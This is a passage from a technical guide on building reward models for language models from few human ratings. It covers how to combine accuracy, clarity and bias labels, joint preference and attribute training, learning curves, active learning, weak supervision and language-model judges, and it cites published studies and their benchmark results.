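| Fixed weights: accurate 0.6, clear 0.3, not biased 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.740 | C |
| Minimum of the three | 0.600 | 0.550 | A |

Text A leads by 0.35 on clarity and text C leads by 0.20 on accuracy. A weighted sum therefore puts text C first only if accuracy has more than 1.75 times the weight of clarity.

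Averaging the heads' predictions with equal weights needs no fitting, but a head whose predictions hardly vary has little effect on the ranking. Dividing each head's predictions by their standard deviation corrects this, though it also increases the influence of a head whose predictions hardly vary because it has learned nothing. Adding more criteria doesn't always help. In one experiment described later, a single criterion worked better as a reward than the average of three.

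Fixed weights let the developer state priorities openly. A developer who also has overall verdicts can fit the weights to them with logistic regression:

p(helpful) = σ(b + w₁ · accurate + w₂ · clear + w₃ · not biased)

This requires fitting only four numbers, so 800 verdicts should be plenty for the accuracy and clarity weights. The bias weight will be unreliable because only 24 training texts are biased. The developer should fit the weights to predictions for texts that the heads didn't train on, such as those from the five development groups described earlier. Heads usually predict labels better on their training texts than on new ones, so using predictions for training texts would make the noisier heads look more reliable than they are.

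The weights can also depend on the prompt, so that accuracy counts more in a physics explanation than in a birthday poem. This requires many more ratings, as a later example shows.

All these rules let a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another, unlike taking the minimum score or setting a threshold. For example, a developer could reject every text with a predicted accuracy below 0.7 and rank the rest by clarity, which would eliminate text A. But thresholds depend on well-calibrated probabilities, and a cutoff of 0.55 would have let text A through and ranked it first. Taking the minimum also gives reinforcement learning little signal, because improving any quality except the weakest leaves the reward unchanged.

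The rules favouring text A can be reasonable given the predictions they combine. Suppose that raters approve only of texts that are accurate, clear and unbiased, and that the three predictions are independent. Multiplying them then gives the chance of approval, which is 0.51 for text A and 0.42 for text C, so text A is the better choice on those predictions. The error is in the accuracy head, which gives a false explanation 0.60. Adjusting the weights until text C wins would hide that error for this pair and might create new ones elsewhere.

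### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

A rater who gives an overall verdict has weighed one quality against another, usually without saying how. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) told annotators to settle trade-offs by an explicit order of priority: following the instructions, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. Under that rule, text C beats text A no matter how much clearer text A is.

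The project mainly aimed to compare ratings with preferences on the same responses. Annotators rated two responses to each prompt on HelpSteer2's five attributes, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could mark both responses as invalid. The researchers sent each pair to three to five annotators.

For each pair, the researchers averaged the three most similar judgements. They discarded the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Much of that rise follows automatically from removing disagreements. The filtering still seems to have been useful, since putting the 10% back lowered the best combined model's score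 by one point.

Preferences and ratings contained similar but not identical information. The strength of a preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings. But when both responses had the same rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

Wang and colleagues then trained the same 70-billion-parameter language model in several ways and tested each version on RewardBench.

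| Training data | RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Preferences, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences, using strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with strength | 93.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then pairs made from the ratings | 92.9 |
| Preferences with strength, then helpfulness ratings | 92.2 |

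One way to use preference strength was to multiply the Bradley-Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3, so that a "much better" pair counted as much as three "slightly better" pairs. An alternative loss, which requires a bigger score gap for stronger preferences, scored 91.5, no better than ignoring strength. This alternative can penalise a model heavily even when it ranks the pair correctly. If the better response scores 1 point higher and annotators called it "much better", the loss is 2.13, compared with 0.94 for the multiplied version.

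Training on ratings first and preferences second gave the best results. Moving the weights further in the direction that preference training had moved them raised the score again, to 94.1. The reverse order gave worse results, probably because preference scores have no fixed scale. The final model's rewards on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, so a head that starts with scores like these makes large errors when it begins learning to predict ratings from 0 to 4.

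These differences are small. RewardBench has 2,985 comparisons, so chance can move a score near 93% by about half a point. The researchers also used RewardBench to choose which saved version of each model to report, which inflates the scores. The five-attribute model scored lower than the model trained only on helpfulness, even though the researchers chose its attribute weights by searching for those that did best on RewardBench. Combining labels may therefore not improve on a single overall rating.

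Training the model on pairs made from the helpfulness ratings, with the higher-rated response treated as the preferred one, did not improve it. Its score went from 93.0 to 92.9. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who rate responses individually have different expectations from people who compare them. Someone can reasonably give two responses a 3 and still prefer one. Another, simpler reason is that the model had already trained on those ratings, so the pairs contained no new information, just as 240,000 pairs add no information to the 1,000 verdicts they come from.

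The conversion also did poorly when the researchers trained a generator directly on pairs. On AlpacaEval, an automatic comparison with another model's answers, training on real preferences raised the generator's score from 38.1 to 40.4, while training on converted ratings lowered it to 32.6. On Arena Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, the score fell from 55.7 to 52.8 with real preferences and to 47.7 with converted ratings.

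Annotators also explained in writing why they preferred one response. Models trained to write such a justification before naming the better response scored at most 88.1, while a model trained to name it straight away scored 90.0. The written justifications did not help in this experiment, though annotators had little guidance on how to write them. Yes-or-no labels are more uniform and may be easier to learn from.

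### Training on preferences and attributes together

Instead of training on one kind of feedback after the other, a developer can use both at once. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, attached a preference head and several attribute heads to one language model and trained everything together. The loss adds the two familiar parts:

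−log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected) + Σₖ (predicted ratingₖ − actual ratingₖ)²

Each part of the loss is an average over its own dataset, and the two datasets can contain different texts. A small project could replace the preference loss with binary cross-entropy on yes-or-no verdicts.

The argument is that each kind of feedback improves the shared representation used to predict the other. Attribute ratings teach the language model to represent distinctions the preference head can use, such as the difference between a concise correct answer and a rambling one. Preference pairs are easier to collect in large numbers, and they help the model separate good responses from bad ones, so the attribute heads need fewer ratings.

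Zhang and colleagues support this with two theorems. One concerns the average attribute score, r_m, and the preference score, r_s:

r_m ≥ c · r_s − ε

The constant c is positive if preferences and attribute ratings tend to rise together. A high preference score then guarantees a minimum average attribute score. This guarantee may be weak because ε can be large, and a text with a higher guaranteed minimum doesn't necessarily have a higher average attribute score.

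The other theorem treats every label as another measurement of the shared weights. Suppose preferences provide 100 units of information about one weight and attribute ratings add 50. The variance of the estimate is one divided by the information, so it falls from 0.0100 to 0.0067. The theorem assumes a large sample and labels that depend on the same features as the preference. With 800 texts, or with a label unrelated to helpfulness, joint training could also make the reward model worse.

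In the experiments, one configuration used 40,000 preference pairs and 20,000 responses that people rated. Another used 400,000 pairs and 240,000 responses that GPT models rated. The table shows RewardBench scores for each kind of head, trained alone and then jointly. The score for the attribute heads is the plain average of their predictions.

| Language model and data | Preference head, alone → joint | Attribute heads, alone → joint |
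|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, smaller | 64.2 → 71.0 | 55.8 → 65.4 |
| Gemma 2B, larger | 68.2 → 72.8 | 50.6 → 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B, smaller | 68.5 → 77.8 | 66.0 → 79.9 |
| Mistral 7B, larger | 76.3 → 79.8 | 76.3 → 80.7 |

Joint training helped in all eight comparisons. The preference head gained more in the smaller configuration, which is encouraging for small projects, but that configuration also used a different source of attribute ratings. Other ways of improving a preference-only model came closer to the joint preference head, but the best of them still trailed it by 0.3 to 1.5 points.

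The joint models also had more data than either kind of head alone, which may account for part of the gain. A preliminary experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model avoids this problem by making the pairs from the same HelpSteer2 ratings used to train the attribute heads. Joint training raised the attribute heads' score from 51.3% to 56.8%, but the starting score was barely better than guessing between two responses. Converted pairs may help a model that has learned almost nothing from the ratings without helping one that already scores 93%, which would reconcile this result with the failure of converted ratings in HelpSteer2-Preference.

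Part of the attribute heads' weakness may come from averaging. HelpSteer2's attributes include verbosity and complexity, and an equal average rewards both. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small network to choose attribute weights for each prompt. A Mistral 7B model trained on the same smaller datasets scored 89.0 with this network and 79.9 with the plain average. If the rest of the training was the same, better weights added 9.1 points. That gain matters more than the paper's headline result, in which the same model beat a 70-billion-parameter one by 0.2 points.

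The paper also states that training on 20,000 human-rated responses gave better results than training on 240,000 machine-rated ones. This was true for Gemma 2B, whose attribute heads scored 55.8 with human ratings and 50.6 with machine ratings, but not for Mistral 7B, which scored 66.0 with human ratings and 76.3 with machine ratings. The two datasets also rate different attributes, so even the Gemma comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human versus machine rating.

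When the researchers trained a generator with the preference-only reward model, its answers became more complex and verbose but less helpful, correct and coherent. When they used the joint preference head instead, all five attributes improved. Those scores came from the joint model's own attribute heads, so they are weak evidence by themselves. But in the smaller configuration, GPT-4o also chose the answers from joint training over those from preference-only training 75.7% of the time.

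### Separate rewards for separate errors

An older project gave different parts of a text different rewards. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked people to mark errors in answers to factual questions. The training set had roughly 2,850 answers with this feedback, so it is one of the few studies close in size to a small project. The answers were a few sentences long, and the researchers trained one reward model for each kind of error:

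- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent content, scored for each part of a sentence
- false or unverifiable statements, scored for each sentence
- missing information, scored once for the whole answer

For comparison, the same workers also chose the better answer from pairs. They agreed more often on each kind of error than on which answer was better, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the error types being defined more concretely. Two people separately marked errors in each of 300 answers, and they rarely chose exactly the same boundaries. They agreed reasonably often on whether a sentence contained a false statement, so the researchers scored whole sentences or parts of sentences instead of the exact words marked.

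Workers took about six minutes per question, either to mark the errors in one answer or to compare four answers with one another. Marking errors therefore covered a quarter as many answers for the same money. The workers who marked errors also wrote a corrected answer, which would have taken some of that time.

The total reward is a weighted sum. Leaving out the usual penalty for straying from the original generator, it is

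Σₖ wₖ × (sum of the scores from reward model k over its segments)

One example in the paper is a two-sentence answer about whether water boils faster at high altitude. The first sentence is false and the second is true. Each scores +0.3 for relevance, but the first scores −0.5 for factual accuracy and the second +0.5. The whole answer scores +0.3 for completeness. With equal weights, the total is 0.9 despite the false sentence. But the generator receives each score at the end of the segment it applies to, so training can discourage the false sentence without discouraging the true one. A single preference reward for the whole answer, −0.35 in this example, can't be used to treat the two sentences differently.

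Because the scores for every sentence are added together, another relevant and true sentence would earn 0.8 whether or not the reader needed it. The reward for relevance has to counteract this by penalising padding, while the reward for completeness penalises omissions. Raising the weight on relevance should therefore produce shorter answers that omit more, and raising the weight on completeness should produce longer answers with more filler. Wu and colleagues report that their reward models competed with one another, and that changing the weights changed the generator's behaviour. No choice of weights is right for every reader, but separate rewards let developers adjust the trade-off.

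Generators trained this way did better on all three kinds of error than generators trained on preferences. It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from having several labels and how much from scoring smaller pieces of text. In a separate experiment on toxic language, the researchers scored only one quality and used the same existing scorer throughout. Scoring after every sentence instead of once per text reduced the toxicity score from 0.130 to 0.081, so finer scoring can help a great deal without extra labels.

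### Weights that depend on the prompt, and heads that may not match their names

ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024 with 8 billion parameters, is a well-known example of prompt-dependent weights. One linear layer turns a representation of the prompt and response into 19 scores, with names such as "helpfulness" and "verbosity". A small network, known as a gating network, reads a representation of the prompt alone and produces 19 weights, gₖ. The reward is the weighted sum

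g₁s₁ + g₂s₂ + … + g₁₉s₁₉

The weights don't depend on the response, so a generator can't change them by writing differently. But learning them takes data. Zhang and colleagues' own gating network needed only 40,000 pairs, but they count 585,400 training samples for ArmoRM's heads and about a million for its gating network. The constructed dataset would give a network only 200 different training questions to learn from. A small team would do better to sort its prompts into two or three types and set the weights for each by hand, similar to how the RLBFF researchers chose a principle for each type of question.

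Named scores help explain a reward only if they measure what their names suggest. An informal, unreviewed audit posted online in 2026 tested this for ArmoRM's heads. Across 1,600 responses, 25 of the 171 pairs of heads had correlations above 0.7, and the correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.94. The heads' weights pointed in nearly independent directions, so most of the correlation probably came from the representation they share.

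The audit then counted how often each head gave a higher score to the response that people had preferred. Only one of the 19 heads reached 65% on 800 pairs from a public dataset of helpful and harmless replies, while 17 did on RewardBench. The low scores on the public dataset don't necessarily mean the heads are faulty, because some, such as the verbosity head, aren't meant to predict preferences. That head reached only 39% on the public dataset, which could mean that people preferred shorter replies.

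A better test used pairs from HelpSteer2 whose ratings differed by at least two points on one attribute and by at most one point on the others.

| Head | Correct on pairs that differ mainly in that attribute |
|---|---|
| Verbosity | 95.0% |
| Complexity | 85.7% |
| Coherence | 67.1% |
| Helpfulness | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 64.5% |

The heads for style did much better than the heads for substance, though the figure for complexity comes from only 35 pairs. Four other heads predicted differences in helpfulness better than the helpfulness head, reaching 71% or 72%, but with only about 200 pairs, that lead could be due to chance. Some of the attribute names in the audit, including "engagement" and "depth", don't match ArmoRM's published list. Its results for the five HelpSteer attributes are therefore probably the safest to use.

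This pattern is a problem for the developer in the ice example, who needs a reliable accuracy score and already has plenty of ways to detect wordiness. The developer can test an accuracy head by comparing its scores for clear, accurate texts with its scores for clear, inaccurate ones. If the head separates accurate texts from inaccurate ones only when they also differ in clarity, it has learned to score clarity instead of accuracy.

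Less reliable heads should probably count for less. *ENCORE* (2025), which combines scores on separate safety rules, gives less weight to rules with more scattered ratings because they predicted people's preferences less well. It does this without having to fit anything.

This idea can work badly for yes-or-no labels. In the constructed dataset, "biased" would get the largest weight because raters almost always answered "no", which left little scatter, even though the two raters in the earlier example agreed poorly on that label. Scatter can come from careless rating or from real differences between texts. Agreement between raters distinguishes the two, so it is a better basis for the weights.

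### When to keep the overall verdict as the target

A developer who has a verdict for every text doesn't need to combine the labels at all. The verdict head's score can be the entire reward, with the labels used only as extra training signals:

loss = verdict loss + λ × (sum of the label losses)

For text A, the verdict loss is 1.20 and the label losses come to 1.07. With λ at 0.3, the total loss is 1.20 + 0.3 × 1.07, or about 1.52. After training, the developer uses only the verdict head to steer the generator and keeps the label heads to diagnose problems.

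This is probably the best default for a few hundred or a few thousand texts. It requires neither choosing weights nor a complete list of labels. A poor accuracy head also does less damage when it is only a training signal than when it makes up a third of the reward. The overall helpfulness rating beat the tuned combination of five attributes in HelpSteer2-Preference, and adding attribute heads improved the preference head in all four joint-training comparisons.

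If the language model is frozen, the label losses can't affect the verdict head. The developer can instead fit a small logistic regression that predicts the verdict from the verdict head's score and the label predictions, then check on the development sets whether it predicts better than the verdict head alone.

λ should also be chosen on the development sets, using the verdict loss alone. Zhang and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 for the attribute loss. The preference head beat its preference-only counterpart at every value except 10, where it did slightly worse. Trying 0.1, 0.3 and 1 should therefore be enough at first.

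Joint training won't always help, and the simulated feedback in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* may have made it look easier than it is. A real person can rate a text as accurate and clear but reject it for a reason that isn't on the form, or approve it despite marking a fault.

Some projects need to combine the labels explicitly. If the raters are beginners, many will find text A helpful because they can't see the mistake, and a model that predicts their verdicts accurately will give the text a high reward. Accuracy labels from a physicist should then have their own weight or threshold. An explicit combination is also needed if readers need different trade-offs, such as short answers for some and complete answers for others, or if most of the texts have labels but no verdict.

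Bias is a harder case, because a team may consider it unacceptable no matter how helpful the text is. The team could set a threshold on the bias score, but a head trained on 24 examples is too unreliable for that. It would be safer to leave that head out of the reward and use it to pick out texts for a person to check.

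## Getting the most from few ratings

A bias head trained on 24 examples is unreliable. A developer can roughly estimate how many more it needs by drawing a learning curve, which shows how a model's performance changes with the number of ratings it trains on. A learning curve for the accuracy head can also give a rough idea of whether it would improve much if raters judged another 800 texts.

### Drawing a learning curve

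The developer fits the reward model to 100, 200, 400 and 800 texts and tests each version on the same held-out texts. In the constructed dataset, these sizes correspond to 25, 50, 100 and 200 questions, because each question's four answers should stay together. A set of 25 questions can be unusually easy or hard by chance, so the developer should draw about ten sets of that size and average the results. The developer should also choose the L2 penalty separately for each size. Small sets usually need a stronger penalty, so reusing the one chosen for 800 texts would understate how well the model can do with 100.

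Suppose the verdict head gives these invented results.

| Training texts | Verdicts predicted correctly | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66% | |
| 200 | 70% | 4 points |
| 400 | 73% | 3 points |
| 800 | 75% | 2 points |

Always answering "helpful" would be right 60% of the time. Each doubling of the number of texts adds less than the one before, so another 800 texts would probably add one or two points. At the timings assumed earlier, raters would need about 21 hours to give each of those texts a verdict and three labels.

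Accuracy on the training texts helps explain a disappointing learning curve. If the model gets 98% of the training texts right but only 70% of new ones, it is memorising, and more ratings should help. If it gets only 72% of the training texts right, more ratings won't help much, because the representation may lack the necessary information or raters may disagree too often for any model to predict them better. Each head needs its own curve, since the clarity head may level off at 400 texts while the accuracy head is still improving.

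The curve applies only to texts like the rated ones. The number of ratings also affects how strongly a developer can optimize the generator for high scores, but measuring that requires a different test.

### Why error falls with the square root of d/n

As a rule of thumb from statistical theory, if a head has d weights and trains on n ratings, the error in its scores is roughly proportional to √(d/n). Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many ratings.

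The rule follows from Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the data determine a model's weights. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give it for pairwise preferences and a linear head:

I = Σ p(1 − p)(h₁ − h₂)(h₁ − h₂)ᵀ

Here h₁ and h₂ are the representations of the two texts in a pair, p is the probability that the first text wins, and the sum runs over all pairs. For yes-or-no verdicts, a single representation h replaces the difference, and p is the probability of "yes". Each rating adds a term, so the information grows in proportion to n and the variance of each estimated weight falls as 1/n. A text's score combines all d weights, so its variance for a typical text is about d / (n p(1 − p)). Since p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, the typical error is at least 2√(d/n).

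The table shows that minimum for a head with 20 weights and its effect on the prediction for a text whose true probability of being called helpful is 0.70.

| Ratings | Typical error in the score | Predicted probability, one typical error either way |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.49 to 0.85 |
| 200 | 0.63 | 0.55 to 0.81 |
| 400 | 0.45 | 0.60 to 0.79 |
| 800 | 0.32 | 0.63 to 0.76 |

A head on Gemma 2B has 2,048 weights. With 800 ratings, the rule would give it a typical error of 3.2, which would make its scores worthless. Real heads do much better because most of the weights hardly matter. With an L2 penalty, the number to use for d is an effective one:

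d_eff = Σⱼ aⱼ / (aⱼ + c)

where aⱼ is the amount of information the ratings contain about direction j of the representation, and c is the strength of the penalty. A direction with much more information than c counts as nearly one weight, and a direction with much less counts as almost none. Suppose that 30 directions have nine times as much information as the penalty, and that the other 2,018 have a hundredth as much. The 30 strong directions count as 27 weights and all the others together count as 20, so the effective d is 47.

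Pretraining makes a small effective d useful. A pretrained language model already represents topic, tone and sentence structure, so the differences raters notice often lie along a few strong directions. The head only has to learn from the ratings which of those directions matter. A model starting from random weights would have to learn what words mean from the same 800 ratings. Shen and colleagues conjecture that language models' representations are already close to the features a linear head needs.

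However, if the signs that a physics explanation is wrong lie along a weak direction, the penalty suppresses them too, and the accuracy head will keep predicting poorly until it has many more ratings.

### Published learning curves

There seems to be no published learning curve from 2025 or 2026 for reward models trained on 100 to 1,000 human ratings of text. The closest is Xie and colleagues' curve for their linear head, which nearly levels off by 1,500 labels, but a language model produced those labels.

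Some older results are less encouraging. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) trained DeBERTa V3, a small encoder, on parts of several preference datasets. Guessing would give an F1 of about 50%.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | F1 (%) by number of training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | People | 1,448: 53.1; 2,895: 53.8; 7,236: 56.1; 14,472: 59.5 |
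| UltraFeedback, overall scores | GPT-4 | 968: 58.1; 2,419: 61.4; 4,828: 64.3 |
| UltraFeedback, average of separate ratings | GPT-4 | 1,146: 65.1; 2,863: 69.0; 5,726: 71.6 |

With 1,448 human preferences, the encoder did hardly better than guessing. Doubling the data added only 0.6 points at first, but doubling it from 7,236 to 14,472 preferences added 3.4. Small early gains are therefore weak evidence that more ratings won't help, at least for an encoder with many weights to adjust.

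GPT-4's preferences were much easier to predict than people's, especially when they were averaged from its ratings of separate qualities. Each model was tested on the same kind of labels it was trained on, so the higher scores don't show that models trained on GPT-4's labels judge texts better. But they suggest that a learning curve based on machine labels will make a project with human raters look easier than it is.

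In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on users' reactions to chatbot replies. The models generally performed better with more data. For a given amount of data, they performed better when the reactions came from ten times as many users. More users probably also asked more varied questions, which may explain part of the improvement. Either way, the result is a reason to spread 800 ratings over many questions and several raters.

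### Rare labels run out first

Multi-label training needs more ratings than binary training, because a head can't learn to recognise a quality from a handful of examples. The table shows how many examples of the rarer answer to each question the constructed dataset contains at each training set size.

| Rarer answer | 100 texts | 200 texts | 400 texts | 800 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not helpful (40%) | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
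| Not clear (25%) | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Not accurate (20%) | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Biased (3%) | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 |

The factor p(1 − p) shows how serious the shortage is. It is 0.24 for "helpful" and 0.029 for "biased", so each bias label contains about an eighth as much information about the weights as a verdict. By this measure, 800 bias labels contain about as much information as 97 verdicts. Raters reading at random would need to go through nearly 11,000 texts to find 320 biased ones.

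Low scores can also be scarce in graded ratings. In HelpSteer2, the average coherence rating was 3.64 out of 4, so the training data contains few incoherent responses.

A developer can find rare examples faster by searching for texts similar to those already found. For each of the 24 biased texts, the developer could look up the eight unrated texts with the most similar representations, which gives up to 192 candidates. If a fifth of them were biased, raters would find about 38 new examples, compared with about six in a random sample of the same size. But this search favours kinds of bias that raters have already seen. It also makes bias look more common than it is, so the developer has to correct the predicted probabilities afterwards.

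### Ten thousand careful pairs or 26 million

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had at least three people rate each response, and added two more if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. Agreement was poor at first, with a weighted kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness. Wang's team clarified the guidelines for unclear cases and kept only the three most similar ratings of each response, and the annotation company removed unreliable annotators. These changes raised kappa to 0.706. Dropping prompts where the ratings still differed by more than two points raised it to 0.791. The team and the company discarded about half of the annotations.

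They then trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2 and on three older datasets.

| Training data | RewardBench (%) | RewardBench's optional older tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 66.5 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 66.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 68.8 |
| HelpSteer | 66.1 | 67.7 |

HelpSteer2 has 10,681 pairs, HH-RLHF has about 169,000, and HelpSteer has 37,000 responses, each rated by one person. HelpSteer2 is the smallest of the three datasets, but it did best on the main test by a wide margin.

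Careful rating probably explains only part of this. HelpSteer2's responses came from stronger and more varied generators, and its prompts were closer to everyday chatbot use. The researchers also chose the learning rate for HelpSteer2 and reused it for the other datasets. HelpSteer2 came last on the older tests, though all four scores were close.

A team that wanted 800 texts rated to this standard would need about 4,800 ratings if it kept three per text and discarded half. Wang and colleagues did not test whether using the same number of ratings to cover more texts, with one rater each, would have worked better.

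Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, took nearly the opposite approach. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million. People checked a small share of the pairs under a strict protocol, and language models labelled many more. The researchers trained a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs, tested it on the human-checked ones, and searched for up to eight new pairs similar to each pair it got wrong. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. Reward models and language models then filtered the remaining pairs without human help.

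The resulting model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8. Liu and colleagues found that more data helped only when it was curated. In an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs didn't improve on the starting model, while adding curated pairs kept raising the score. About 290,000 pairs from the curated set, 1.8% of the 16 million, were enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

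Some arithmetic about wrong labels helps reconcile the two projects. When both answers are about equally likely and a share ε of the labels are wrong at random, each label contains about (1 − 2ε)² as much information about the weights as a correct one.

| Share of labels wrong | Value of each label | Labels needed to match 288 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.81 | 356 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 800 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 7,200 |
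| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

A small, careful dataset can therefore beat one several times its size. Adding data also helps, as long as clearly more than half of the new labels are right. If more than half are wrong, reversing them makes them useful. Liu and colleagues reversed the labels on pairs they had discarded, and the average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that most of those labels were wrong.

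The formula assumes that raters' mistakes are random. If raters consistently prefer long texts, collecting more of their ratings only reinforces the reward model's bias toward length.

The Skywork project's test of how people checked the pairs may be its most useful part for a small team. The same annotators worked on three comparable sets under different conditions.

| What annotators could use | Average benchmark score |
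|---|---|
| No new annotations (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 |
| The above, with notes on what a good response needs | 72.1 |
| The above, with search engines and other tools | 74.2 |

In the ice example, a rater who looks up whether water expands when it freezes will mark text A as inaccurate, even if she would otherwise have missed the mistake. Looking things up takes time, so a team might allow it only for the accuracy question. Liu and colleagues also let annotators consult language models, as long as the annotators made the final judgement, so the labels weren't purely human.

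### Choosing which texts to rate

When a developer has many texts but few ratings, they can use active learning, which means having raters judge the texts whose ratings would be most useful for training the model. Shen and colleagues use a classical method called D-optimal design, choosing each batch of pairs to make the determinant of the Fisher information matrix as large as possible.

Suppose, for example, that each representation has only two numbers and that the model gives both texts in every pair an equal chance of winning, so p(1 − p) is 0.25. If a batch has two pairs and in both the texts differ only in the first number, by 1, the determinant is 0, because neither pair provides information about the second weight. If the texts in the second pair instead differ only in the second number, by 1, the determinant is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. But if the model gives one text in that second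 pair a 99% chance of winning, the determinant falls to about 0.0025. The method therefore favours varied pairs with uncertain outcomes.

The researchers tested eight ways of choosing pairs, using representations from three language models and prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round, they used each method to pick 125 to 1,000 pairs from about 20,000 candidates, labelled the pairs with an existing reward model, and retrained their own. D-optimal design, with or without the information from earlier rounds, gave the best results and varied least from run to run. It worked better with small batches. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain predictions is simpler but was less stable.

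People may not benefit as much as these simulations suggest. The formula gives the highest value to pairs that the model scores as evenly matched, and many of those will be hard for people to judge too. If the rater can only guess, the label contains no information, even if the formula gives the pair a high value.

A project with a budget of 800 ratings could have raters judge 200 randomly chosen texts, fit a first model, and then choose six batches of 100. If each representation has 2,048 numbers, the matrix for a batch of 100 always has a determinant of 0. Shen and colleagues solve this in one version by adding a small constant to the matrix's diagonal. The test texts should still come from a random sample, because the chosen texts are unusual by design.

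### Writing rules that label more texts

Another way to extend a small dataset is weak supervision, in which simple rules label texts that no one has rated. Hauptvogel and colleagues wrote rules that favored the response that was longer, harder to read, more repetitive in vocabulary or more positive in tone, or that contained more numbers. For one dataset, they added rules against offensive words. Each rule could abstain when the result was unclear. A program called Snorkel then combined the rules' votes, giving more weight to the more accurate rules, and the researchers kept the labels with the highest confidence.

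The gains were small on HH-RLHF, where the original preferences came from people. Adding 1,051 weak labels to 1,448 human ones raised F1 from 53.1% to 54.1%. With 7,236 or more human labels, weak labels didn't help, and adding too many made most models worse. The largest gain was on another human-labelled dataset, MT-Bench, where 16,522 weak labels raised F1 from 71.2% to 78.2%. But that test had only 386 examples, and the researchers reported the best of many attempts on it.

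Rules like these can teach a model the shortcuts that multi-label feedback is meant to prevent. In HH-RLHF, the combined rules matched people's choices only 53% of the time. With random mistakes, 1,000 such labels would be about as useful as four correct ones, but these mistakes are systematic because the rules reward length and style. For a prompt asking when Nebraska joined the union, the rules ranked "What year?" above the correct answer, "1867".

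A rule that checks something raters care about is less risky. For example, a developer could mark an explanation of ice as inaccurate if it contains "water shrinks as it freezes". Such a rule covers few texts, but most of its labels will be right.

### Using a language model as a rater

A language model can supply the missing ratings, but earlier comparisons with human ratings gave mixed results. With one language model, 20,000 human-rated responses did better than 240,000 machine-rated ones, but with another they did worse. In the Skywork project, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3.

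Language models can agree with one another and still be wrong. In a 2026 study of counterspeech (replies that challenge hateful posts), models agreed with one another more than they agreed with experts. A majority vote among models or raters can't correct mistakes they share. A developer can check for such mistakes by having a model label 100 texts that people have already rated. If the model's kappa with the raters is much lower than the raters' kappa with one another, its labels shouldn't replace theirs.

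Human ratings can still improve a model's judgments if the developer puts them in its prompt. Liu and colleagues found that the reward model scored 0.9 points higher when the language models labelling the data were shown similar pairs already labelled by people than when they were shown no examples.

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) takes this further. Its dataset has 1,350 pairs of responses by AI agents that send messages on a user's behalf, about as many as a small project might collect. It is also a good example of combined feedback, because annotators marked whether each response leaked sensitive information and whether it left out something relevant, then also chose the better response and explained their choice in writing.

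The written reasons would be hard to use in an ordinary reward model. Tamber and colleagues instead give them to a language model acting as a judge:

1. The generator writes several new responses to a prompt that people have annotated.
2. The judge reads the task, the two old responses, and everything the annotators recorded about them.
3. It compares every pair of new responses on a scale from −2 to +2. It does this twice, with the order reversed, to cancel any preference for the response it sees first.
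4. Each new response's reward is its average margin over the others.

The researchers report that the annotations made judges more reliable and that small agents trained with this reward followed human privacy norms more closely. They also found that this approach can work better than training a reward model on the annotations.

A developer with the constructed dataset could do the same. When the model judges a new explanation of why ice floats, the developer would give it the raters' verdicts and labels for the four existing ones, including that text A was clear but inaccurate. If no one has rated any answers to a question, the developer would have to supply ratings of answers to similar questions, as Liu and colleagues did, and those may be less useful.

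This approach takes more computation each time it scores texts. Comparing eight responses in both orders takes 56 judgements, while a trained reward model needs eight scores. Poor annotations also mislead the judge. In PrivacyAlign, kappa was 0.61 for preferences and 0.56 for leaks, but only 0.12 for omissions. Annotators marked 16.5% of responses as leaving something out, and such a low rate lowers kappa. They also hadn't seen the emails and other records the agent had read, so they mostly had to judge what was missing from one response by comparing it with the other.

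### Extending critiques to the rest of the data

Written critiques can also serve as training data. A generative reward model is a language model that writes a critique of two responses and then picks the better one. Training usually rewards it for the right choice, which it can make half the time by guessing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that when Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique failed to match the human critique's main points 26% of the time. For a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the figure was 44%.

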